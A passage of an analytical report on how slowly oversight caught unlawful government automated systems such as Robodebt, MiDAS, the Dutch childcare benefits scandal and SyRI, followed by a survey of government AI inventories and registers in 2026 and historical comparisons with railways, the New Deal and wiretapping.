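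The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, followed a year later. The Associated Press' *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020) describes public questioning of officials up to the prime minister, Mark Rutte. His government resigned in January 2021. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people had applied for recognition as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials had to examine each application. By 2025 Palmen was the junior minister in charge of the compensation, and the government was aiming to finish by the end of 2027, eight years after the ruling.

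### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan built its system after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). Auditors then criticised the agency for being too lenient. The state Auditor General estimated that missed overpayments and fraud had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011).

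MiDAS, which the agency switched on in October 2013, compared claimants' statements with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When the records didn't match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no satisfactory answer arrived within about ten days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, so a worker accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 might owe $10,000, including repayment. The agency could take this from wages and tax refunds.

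By the state's count, MiDAS accused about 40,000 people in this way. The agency's first review covered some 22,000 of those cases and found no fraud in 93%. A later review found no fraud in 85% of all the automated cases and in 44% of other cases, where an employee had played some part. Some of these people may have been overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. The state auditor similarly found that fraud decisions were upheld in only 8% of appeals, but that figure is less informative because innocent people are more likely to appeal.

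Many people had no chance to appeal in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that an April 2016 audit found the agency had failed in 2014 to properly notify the people it accused. Some learned they had been accused when the money disappeared from their pay. A group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. No judge had yet ruled against the agency, and the two critical audits came out the following year, so the lawsuit and the publicity around it were probably the main reasons for the change.

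Stopping new accusations didn't cancel the old ones. The agency finished its first review of past cases only in 2016, and it agreed to review the rest when it settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017. It eventually refunded about $21 million. Victims who also wanted damages had to sue the state separately, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had no right to damages, and lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced a deal, which Michigan Public (2022) put at $20 million.

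Only about 8,100 of the 40,000 people could share in the settlement, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan requires people to give notice of a claim against the state within six months of the injury. The lawsuit began in September 2015, so anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March that year was too late. This excluded the people MiDAS harmed earliest, and the poor notices help explain why they hadn't complained sooner.

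### The three lags

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-2015 | 2013 | October 2013 |
| First documented warning | Late 2014, in-house lawyers | By March 2017, in-house lawyer | By April 2015, federal lawsuit |
| First adverse ruling, audit or official report | 2016, tribunal (full reasons in March 2017) | August 2017, National Ombudsman | February 2016, state auditor |
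| Suspension | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Compensation | Refunds from 2020; damages in 2022 and from late 2026 | €30,000 payments from 2021; cases still open in 2025 | Refunds by 2017; damages agreed in 2022 |
| **Oversight lag** | **About 4 years 5 months** | **About 6 years** | **1 year 11 months** |

These lags depend on which start and end dates are used. Robodebt's lag is only about three years and two months if counted from the full online launch in September 2016. The Dutch lag is much longer if counted from the all-or-nothing rule, which is older than the risk model. The Dutch end date is also the least exact, because the Council of State ended the rule that created the huge debts, not the use of risk scores. Michigan's end date of August 2015 made no difference to workers whose wages the agency was already taking.

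Most of the delay in Australia came after somebody in authority had identified the problem. The suspension came almost five years after the first legal advice and two years and eight months after Carney's first decision. In the Netherlands, the law changed two years and seven months after Palmen's memo. Detecting the problem sooner would have helped little in either case unless someone able and willing to act had also learned of it.

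### A system stopped on principle

In February 2020, four months after the Council of State changed course, another Dutch court stopped a fraud-detection system without having to identify anyone who had been wrongly accused. *System Risk Indication*, or SyRI, combined tax, benefits, housing and other records from many public bodies and flagged addresses where fraud seemed likely. Dutch authorities had used it in only a handful of projects, in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief in which he warned of threats to "the poorest in society", as quoted in a legal note from the American Society of International Law.

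The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court explains that the law didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, largely because it was too opaque and offered too few safeguards. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor residents could check how it worked. The government chose not to appeal.

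The SyRI law dated from 2014 and stood for more than five years, so the lag was not especially short. But few people suffered in the meantime, because the challengers didn't have to wait for victims before suing. Dutch law lets an organisation sue in the general interest, whereas an American federal court would normally have required a plaintiff with a concrete injury. The judges could also rule on the legislation itself, so the government couldn't end the case by cancelling one person's debt, as Australia did with Masterton's.

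If a court finds fault with the wording of a law, parliament can pass a better-worded one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The SyRI judgment also did nothing for parents with childcare debts. They were victims of a much bigger system and were still waiting for their money when the court stopped SyRI, which authorities had barely used.

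### Which checks worked

Australian tribunals corrected individual errors well but had almost no effect on the system. The problem was the tribunals' design more than their speed, since a single published and binding decision in 2017 might have been enough to change it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level decisions that raise significant points of law, and requiring the department to bring them to senior officials' attention.

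The two ombudsmen failed for different reasons. Officials did not honestly hand over the documents the Australian ombudsman depended on, while the Dutch ombudsman had the facts but lacked the power to stop the decisions. A legal duty on officials to help the ombudsman, which the Royal Commission also recommended, addresses only the Australian problem. An ombudsman who can't get a clear answer might also do less harm by reporting that a scheme's legality is unresolved than by approving the scheme. In 2019 the Australian Ombudsman drafted a section that raised doubts about legality, then removed it after the head of Human Services objected.

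Press coverage, even at its height, didn't stop Robodebt. It seems to have mattered more in the Netherlands and Michigan, perhaps because there were also members of parliament who could demand documents, or a lawsuit that could impose costs. Legislatures and formal inquiries mostly acted late. Australia's Royal Commission began almost three years after averaging stopped, following a change of government, and the Dutch committee reported 14 months after the Council of State's ruling. They mainly explained what had happened and pushed for redress.

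In Australia, the practice ended when the government faced the prospect of a Federal Court judgment. In the Netherlands, it ended when the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law. Neither government could confine the effect of such a ruling to one case. Test cases therefore have the best record of the checks here, but that record is still weak. The Australian cases needed claimants who would persist after the department had offered them a way out, and lawyers who would represent people with little money. The Dutch court had upheld the practice for years before changing its position.

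Overseers had also helped create the pressure for these systems. Michigan's auditor criticised the agency for missing fraud two years before MiDAS. The Dutch inquiry of 2024 blamed members of parliament and the press for stirring up alarm about benefit fraud. In Australia, a minister promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". An auditor who reports only missed fraud gives an agency reason to accuse more people. Auditors could easily correct this by reporting false accusations in the same table.

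### Arithmetic and machine learning

Robodebt divided one number by another, and MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules, so one could object that neither shows anything about AI. Bill Browne argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt. He blames people for choosing the scheme, but says automated data matching "made it possible".

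The objection is right about the cause of the delay in Australia. Officials hid the legal advice and ignored the tribunal, and they could have done both with any technology. If software had detected the flaw, the department would have learned only what its lawyers had already told it. The software might have been more useful outside the department, for instance to a legal charity comparing hundreds of tribunal decisions, but only if the tribunal had published them.

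All three systems let a government accuse far more people than its staff could have investigated, and left the accused to prove their innocence. An AI agent that assembles a case and drafts a letter makes this approach even easier. The Dutch model, which did learn from past cases, also suggests that machine learning can make a fault harder to see. A claimant with her payslips could show that Robodebt's figures were wrong, but a Dutch parent had no way of knowing that her nationality had raised her score. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled on the use of nationality only in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use.

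Robodebt was also unusually easy to stop once it reached court, because it made the same mistake in every case and one declaration could cover them all. A trained model has no single rule for a court to strike down, and a language-model agent might misread a lease in one file and overlook a payslip in another. Lawyers would then have to prove a pattern from error rates, which the agency may not have measured. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though it used simple arithmetic and anyone could explain how it broke the law. There is little reason to expect a system that is harder to explain to be stopped sooner, unless agencies have to test it and publish the results. Under Caputo's proposed dossier, for example, the department would have had to record its 95% figure before launch, in a file that a court could read.

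### Famous failures

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. Suppose governments run 100 such systems and 20 of them break the law. Staff catch ten of the 20 during trials, as Amsterdam did when it found that its Smart Check model was biased, and few people hear of them. Five run for years and end in scandal, and five are never discovered. Anyone who studied only the five scandals would miss the 80 lawful systems and conclude that unlawful ones usually last for years.

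Relying on famous cases could bias the estimated lag in either direction. Long-running failures hurt more people and attract more attention, so famous cases probably overstate the typical lag among discovered failures. But they leave out undiscovered failures, whose lag is still growing. The three cases also come from wealthy democracies with active courts and newspapers. Where tribunals can't rule against a ministry, a practice like Robodebt may continue until the government itself decides to end it.

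Even a small number of failures can show that particular safeguards are unreliable. Australia had an ombudsman, a tribunal, an information commissioner and an office that coordinated government legal work, but none of them stopped an unlawful scheme that government lawyers had questioned before it started. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers would need to audit a random sample from a complete list of the systems governments use, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

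## What overseers can see of government AI in 2026

The United States comes closest to a complete list of the AI systems its government uses. Federal law requires agencies to publish an inventory every year. The 2025 inventory, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of its entries are retired systems.

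Even the inventory's growth is uncertain. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70% in a year, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* says the total more than doubled. The outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 list. Much of the increase came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. NASA told FedScoop that it had begun listing research projects it used to leave out, and that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Excluding NASA, FedScoop's growth figure falls to about 50%.

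Entries also vary widely in scale. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot available to 10,000 employees may therefore take up one line in a separate list, while a laboratory project gets its own entry in the main list.

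People outside government can still learn useful things from the public inventory. It lists two tools at the Administration for Children and Families that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These tools resemble the AI system Rozenshtein predicted, which would apply the president's preferences throughout an agency.

### The high-impact label

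Agencies call 445 of the 3,611 uses "high-impact". According to National Law Review's summary of the rules OMB issued in April 2025, the label applies when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, privacy or safety. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, keep a human in charge and give those affected a way to appeal.

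Whether agencies label a use of AI high-impact often depends on whether they consider the AI the "principal basis" for a decision. The rules presume that certain uses are high-impact, but agencies can decide otherwise, and they did so for 110 uses, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many of these agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She calls the definition "extremely narrow". The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision at all, which is much easier to establish. For example, the IRS is piloting a fraud agent that summarises information for an employee, who makes the final judgement. The IRS could argue that the summary is not the principal basis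 for that judgement, even if the employee reads nothing else.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, down from about 16% for roughly equivalent categories a year earlier. NASA's research projects explain part of the fall, since the share without NASA would be about 14%. The Department of Veterans Affairs has most of the high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list of any agency, with 447 active uses according to GovExec (2026), but labels very few of them high-impact.

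Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to each high-impact use or stop using it. The best account of their compliance comes from FedScoop, which asked 28 agencies. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration were among those that had met the requirements. Others were still finishing, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Some had reclassified uses so that the requirements no longer applied, which means the number of high-impact uses can fall without any system becoming safer.

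An agency's own chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Small, short pilots can be exempt too. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, but it is unclear how many they have granted.

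AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that, for each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had written nothing. The figure may overstate the problem because it counts agencies rather than systems, and an agency with no high-impact uses has no safeguards to describe. A blank also doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. Friedler points out that Veterans Affairs published much more about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025, and it may well be taking the same precautions as before, but outsiders can't check.

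### What the tax inspector general found

The public can learn of fewer than half the IRS's AI uses that Congress's auditor, the GAO, knows about. The Treasury's public inventory lists 61, FedScoop reports, while the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025. The other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since disclosing what the IRS looks for could help fraudsters, but it means only official auditors can examine those systems.

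In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, published a report on how the agency controls the risks of AI. According to Bracken, the watchdog examined the documents for five uses of AI. One had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four, the report's "80 percent", had no documents on testing. If the five were a random sample from a long list, the share with documents could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the 80 percent figure doesn't reliably describe the whole agency.

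IRS managers said that staff had checked the data in every case but had not made recording the checks a priority. The inspector general accepted that staff had been carrying out checks, but it is hard for anyone else to tell whether an unrecorded check took place. A claimant's lawyer cannot ask why an error rate was acceptable if nobody wrote it down, and the employee who remembers it may have left. Caputo's proposed dossier would make such records a condition of relying on the model.

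The IRS agreed with the inspector general's findings and said it had already standardised its data checks. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems "as of November 2026", seven months after the government-wide deadline, but the systems stayed in use in the meantime.

### The independence of inspectors general

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Veterans Affairs, which has most of the high-impact AI uses, and Health and Human Services, which has the most AI uses overall. A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

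Governments can also put pressure on overseers through their funding. In October 2025 OMB withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and the website where they publish their reports went offline for a time. The site is working again and includes the September report on the IRS.

That report is evidence that at least one inspector general's office can still criticise its agency in public. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because an inspector general who fears dismissal may choose a safer subject, and nobody can count the audits that were never started. The GAO is less exposed to such pressure. It has criticised the inventory before, when it told fifteen agencies to add missing information to their lists or make them follow the guidance.

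### Britain's register

Britain has no equivalent of the American inventory. In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track its use of AI models. The closest substitute is a public register of algorithmic tools, in which departments describe what each tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. The register had 157 entries on 23 November. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had counted 33 in January 2025, so departments have been catching up.

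The register covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or that deal with people directly. Central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must use it. Local councils and police forces don't have to, although councils run many benefits and the police run the face-recognition cameras. Departments can also withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, including national security and the prevention of crime. Those grounds might cover a model that looks for benefit fraud, the kind of system whose errors would do claimants the most harm.

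Nobody tracks how many tools British departments run that belong on the register, so we don't know what share its 157 entries cover. The register would be nearly 80% complete if there were 200 such tools, but about 8% complete if there were 2,000. The American list has 23 times as many entries, at 3,611, but it includes research projects and internal office tools, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more AI the American government uses.

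### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned public authorities from some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The bans cover social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to make clear that they are software.

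Overseers would learn most from duties in the EU's AI Act that have not yet taken effect. The Act treats many AI systems used in welfare, policing, migration and the courts as high-risk. Before using one, a public authority will have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. It will also have to assign trained staff to oversee the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a major redesign makes the duties apply sooner.

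A ministry that introduces a benefit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply to it. Other laws apply in the meantime. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, and data-protection law already gives regulators some power over such models. But no one can challenge a model without knowing it exists. Even after 2027, police and migration authorities will register their systems in a part of the database that the public can't read.

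### The Chancellor Trap

If overseers can't see most systems, they may have to wait for something to go wrong in public. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that failures are less likely to become public under capable governments. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the final say but the officials who sorted reports and drafted replies gained much of the real power. Niu thinks AI that retrieves, ranks and summarises documents could play the same role in a modern administration. Failures may be absorbed so smoothly that they never cause public controversy.

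Niu tested one implication of this with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of AI failures, has any entry for a country in a given year. Niu measured digital capacity mainly by each country's score, the year before, on the online-services part of the United Nations' e-government index. The models compare each country with itself over time and allow for a steady trend shared by all ten. A separate model tests whether a better-educated population is associated with more AI workers.

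| Outcome | Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded AI failure (linear model) | Online services | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any recorded AI failure (logit model) | Online services | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Recorded failures per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |
| AI workers as a share of the workforce (log) | Human capital | 0.492 | 0.261 | 80 |

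In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in online services on the UN's 0-to-1 index is associated with a fall of ten percentage points in the chance that any failure is recorded. In the logit model, the same rise is associated with a drop of nearly half in the odds. Digital capacity had no clear relationship with the number of failures per head.

These estimates are fragile. With only ten countries, the 95% range for the linear model runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one, so it includes no effect. The logit result is statistically significant, but it uses only six countries, because the other four had a recorded failure either every year or never. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 country-years contain less information than they seem to. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and treats the results as suggestive.

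The two main measures also differ in scope: the index describes government websites and online services, while the database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies. A better system for renewing passports online would be unlikely to stop newspapers from reporting a self-driving car's crash. Counting only failures by public bodies would be a fairer test, although ten countries might then have too few failures to analyse.

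A rival explanation is that capable states fail less, perhaps because they test their systems better and correct mistakes before anyone is hurt. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because an administration that hides its failures and one that has none leave the same public record. Niu still sees some evidence against it in the finding on failures per head, reasoning that if digital capacity made countries safer, it should also reduce the number of failures once any had come to light. But the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest reduction. Niu also describes this test as covering only the years in which a failure was recorded, yet the results list all 80 country-years, so it is unclear what the test compares.

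Niu's examples of silence are Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, both in countries with very high scores for digital government. The Dutch case fits fairly well, since parents could not see their risk scores. Robodebt fits less well, because it continued long after the press had exposed its central error.

The most useful part of Niu's paper may be its proposal that agencies record what their software leaves out when making a decision, since a list of the documents used doesn't show this. A welfare system would also log each record it found but excluded or cut for length, with a standard reason. A reviewer could then see that the system had dropped an employer's letter from a claimant's file, and an auditor could check whether it had done the same in thousands of other cases.

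### Counting systems and counting corrections

Overseers can use a register to decide where to look. It can also show that an agency is disclosing more than it used to, or that two official lists don't match, as with the IRS. But the number of systems listed doesn't show whether anyone has caught an error. It may rise because agencies are using more AI or just reporting more fully, and it may fall because officials have retired systems or relabelled them.

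Evidence that oversight works would have to come from the checks themselves. Niu suggests that a safety reviewer should be able to point to documented cases of delaying or blocking a system. An agency could also publish how many of its flags were wrong, how many people won their appeals and how long the agency took to fix the cause. Suppose one agency lists 100 systems, reports every safeguard as complete and has never halted any of them, while another lists 40, has halted three after testing and publishes its error rates. There is much better evidence that oversight works at the second agency, even though its register is shorter. Amsterdam produced this kind of evidence when it tested Smart Check on real applicants and then abandoned it.

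An auditor could use the American inventory to draw 50 of the 445 high-impact uses at random and ask for their test results. If ten had none, the share without results among all 445 would probably lie between about 10% and 30%. That estimate would be precise enough to act on and far better than an inference from five cases at one agency. The auditor should also sample the 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, because a use wrongly classified this way loses every safeguard.

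## Earlier growth in state power and the checks that followed

Overseers in 2026 can see only part of what governments do with AI. Earlier overseers had a similar problem with railway rates, social security files and wiretaps, and enough time has passed to date their responses. The lags below run from the start of a new state power to the first check that could bind the officials using it. This measure is looser than the oversight lag in the welfare cases, because nobody can say exactly when an official first misused a wiretap or a list of names.

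### Railways

American railway track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and Caputo describes how the law fell behind. When a speeding train killed 29 people at Revere, near Boston, in 1871, an investigation found that the company had broken no law. States tried to control what railways charged, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys across state lines. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) the next year. It could compel testimony, examine the companies' books and demand uniform accounts, which gave the federal government its first national picture of the industry.

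The railways sued, and the courts restrained the commission before it had achieved much. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the ICC power to set future rates, which left it doing little more than collecting data. Congress explicitly granted that power in 1906 and added to it in 1910. A lasting check came in 1913, seven years after the ICC gained real power and 26 years after Congress created it. The Court said that judges would leave the rates to the commission but would examine its record to see whether it had followed fair procedures and relied on sufficient evidence.

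In this case the courts restrained the ICC too much for almost two decades, and farmers and small shippers paid discriminatory rates as a result. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, describes an earlier agency that moved quickly without such review. In 1852 Congress set up a board of inspectors to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but no federal court could review them, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce explosions. People agree on boiler safety more easily than on prices, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much judicial review hindered the ICC.

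### The New Deal

Franklin Roosevelt's government created more than 20 agencies in 1933 and 1934, during the Great Depression. Social Security, which Congress passed in 1935, shows how much the state's reach grew. To pay pensions based on past earnings, the government had to identify every covered worker. It assigned nearly 26 million Social Security numbers in the first four months of registration.

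Caputo credits punch cards with this, but according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), the post office did the first stage with typewriters. Postmen listed the employers on their routes, and 1,017 large post offices typed the workers' cards. Punch cards were used next, in Baltimore, where more than 2,300 machine workers and checkers turned the forms into searchable files. An experienced clerk could then find a worker's number from a name alone in under a minute. The machines made the records much more useful, but the government could not have collected them so quickly without a postal service of over 350,000 people.

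One check on these files came in June 1937, seven months after registration began, when the Social Security Board made its promise of confidentiality binding in its first regulation. The regulation limited who could see the files but not how other agencies could use the Social Security number. In 1943 Roosevelt told agencies to use the number in any new system of permanent account numbers. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and from 1970 banks had to collect it from customers. A government report advised against a national identifier in 1973, and the Privacy Act followed in 1974, but Congress later required the number for food stamps, student loans and school lunches.

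### The Administrative Procedure Act

A general check on the new agencies took longer. The legal scholars Bremer and Kovacs trace the first bills on administrative procedure to 1929, before the New Deal. In 1938 a committee of the American Bar Association accused federal agencies of "administrative absolutism", and critics objected that the same agency could write a rule, prosecute someone for breaking it and judge the case. Congress passed a strict bill in 1940, but Roosevelt vetoed it that December and asked Congress to wait for a committee he had authorised to study the problem. According to a 1947 Department of Justice account, that committee produced 27 studies of individual agencies and the Senate held hearings in 1941, but the war then interrupted the work for several years. The Administrative Procedure Act eventually passed both houses without a dissenting vote, and President Truman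 signed it on 11 June 1946.

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, 13 years after the first New Deal agencies were created. The act requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments, and it lets people wronged by an agency challenge it in court.

Scholars disagree about why Congress finally agreed to stricter procedures. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) argues that New Deal Democrats resisted them while they held the presidency and distrusted the courts. After Roosevelt's death in 1945, they expected to lose the presidency, and Democratic presidents had by then been appointing judges for 13 years. Procedures that made policy hard to change would now protect the New Deal from a Republican president.

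In *The Origins of the APA*, Rabkin objects that such accounts reduce a serious argument about the rule of law to party tactics. Dictatorships were spreading across Europe, and lawyers had reason to worry about officials who treated statutes as a formality. He also finds that the final act owed more to the stricter proposals of the committee's minority than to the majority's. Both accounts may be right, since lawyers could have supplied the text while fear of losing power led the act's opponents to accept it. The end of the war also helps explain why the act passed when it did. If McNollgast's account is correct, a governing party is most likely to accept limits on its own AI systems when it expects its opponents to take over those systems.

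### Complex science and *Chevron*

In the 1960s and 1970s Congress told agencies to control pollution, dangers at work and nuclear risks. The agencies used computer models to predict, for example, how much pollution a new factory would add to the air. The courts responded almost at once because they already had the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to build on. In 1971, a year after a major Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a road through a Memphis park that judges must review an agency's whole record for a clear error of judgment. In 1983 it required agencies to address reasonable alternatives and give adequate reasons for changing policy.

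Other checks developed at the same time. Congress passed a freedom-of-information law in 1966 and soon after required agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1981 President Reagan required agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of new rules.

The *Chevron* decision of 1984 weakened judicial review of federal agencies by requiring judges to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Caputo treats this as a bargain in which judges examined how an agency had reasoned but left technical questions to its experts. It was one way of managing what he calls the capability-accountability trap. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

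### The price in delay

Many legal scholars think these layers of review have badly slowed American rule-making. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined every rule that the Interior Department proposed and issued through public comment between 1950 and 1990. Most took less than a year from proposal to final version, and the great majority took less than two. Rules after 1975, when the procedures had supposedly become a burden, took only slightly longer than earlier ones. According to *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Yackee and Yackee also examined 14,495 rules from across the government, begun between 1988 and 2006, and estimated that most took well under two years.

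Pierce, who acknowledges that he is not neutral, replies that they started measuring too late. Because courts may reject a rule that differs too much from its proposal, an agency has to do most of the work before publishing that proposal. A study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. At that ratio, a rule that takes two years after its proposal takes more than seven in total. Pierce also says that delay is a problem mainly for the hundred or so rules each year with the greatest economic effects, and that averaging them with thousands of minor rules hides the delay.

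His second point is stronger than his first. The ratio comes from air-pollution rules and may be far too high for routine Interior Department rules. But other evidence suggests that difficult rules are slow. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports an average of over four years for rules that begin with an extra round of early notice, though agencies may use that extra round because a rule is contentious. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of only 401 days from first notice to final rule in its sample, but six rules took more than ten years. Procedural checks therefore seem to cause little delay except in a few important cases, where the delay can be long.

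An average duration also does not measure the advantage that procedures give well-organised groups. McNollgast points out that anyone who prefers the status quo gets a second chance to block a change by going to court.

### Wiretapping

Government wiretapping went without an effective check for much longer. Federal agents tapped the lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the agents had not entered his property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning that the government might one day be able to read private papers without taking them out of the drawer.

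The Communications Act of 1934 prohibited people from intercepting and divulging messages, and in 1937 and 1939 the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using wiretaps, or anything learned from them, as evidence. In March 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson banned all wiretapping by the Justice Department. The ban lasted about two months, according to documents of the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. With war under way in Europe, President Roosevelt then told Jackson that he considered electronic surveillance constitutional in some cases. The department took the view that agents could listen as long as nobody disclosed the calls outside the government.

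Excluding evidence from trials restrains only officials who want a conviction. An agent who wants to know what a union leader is planning, or to embarrass him, may never need to go to court. The same problem could arise with AI. A judge can throw out a prosecution that rests on an unlawful face-recognition search, but that does little for someone the police identify at a demonstration and never charge.

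The Supreme Court reversed *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* in December 1967. FBI agents had recorded a gambler by attaching a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Court held that they needed a warrant even though they had not gone inside. Congress set out detailed rules for wiretapping in June 1968. Police had to get a judge's approval before tapping a line, but they could then use the results in court, so the law gave them secure authority to wiretap as well as limiting when they could do it.

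The check came 39 years after *Olmstead* and was still incomplete. The 1968 act left open what the president could do in the name of national security. In June 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for taps on domestic groups considered a security threat, but did not decide whether taps on foreign agents needed them. Ten days later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on warrantless wiretaps and reprinted the judgment in its record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Practices and Procedures of the Department of Justice for Warrantless Wiretapping* (1972).

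### Domestic intelligence

The United States had once restrained political surveillance quickly. In 1924, four years after federal agents rounded up suspected radicals in the Palmer raids, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the Bureau of Investigation, the future FBI, to investigating federal crimes, declaring that it was "not concerned with political or other opinions of individuals". The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* found that this restriction lasted little more than a decade. Like Jackson's ban on wiretaps, it was the executive's own rule, which the executive could drop without approval from a court or Congress.

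In the mid-1930s Roosevelt gave the FBI a vague order to investigate "subversive activities". The agency kept efficient files and could retrieve them quickly. Francis Biddle, an Attorney General of the 1940s, later worried about its 10 million personal files and what he called its "virtual freedom from control". His words were quoted at a Church Committee hearing. Between 1940 and 1973 the FBI and the CIA violated federal law by running twelve secret programmes for opening mail. The National Security Agency obtained millions of Americans' telegrams unrelated to foreign targets.

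Congress had the authority to investigate the FBI's domestic intelligence system from the time the executive set it up in 1936. Yet the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) states that no earlier Congress had made a substantial inquiry into the FBI's domestic intelligence policies. People outside Congress had to expose the system. In March 1971, burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. Around the same time, a Senate subcommittee revealed that the Army had been watching civilians. More press reports followed, and the Senate created the Church Committee in January 1975, five months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate.

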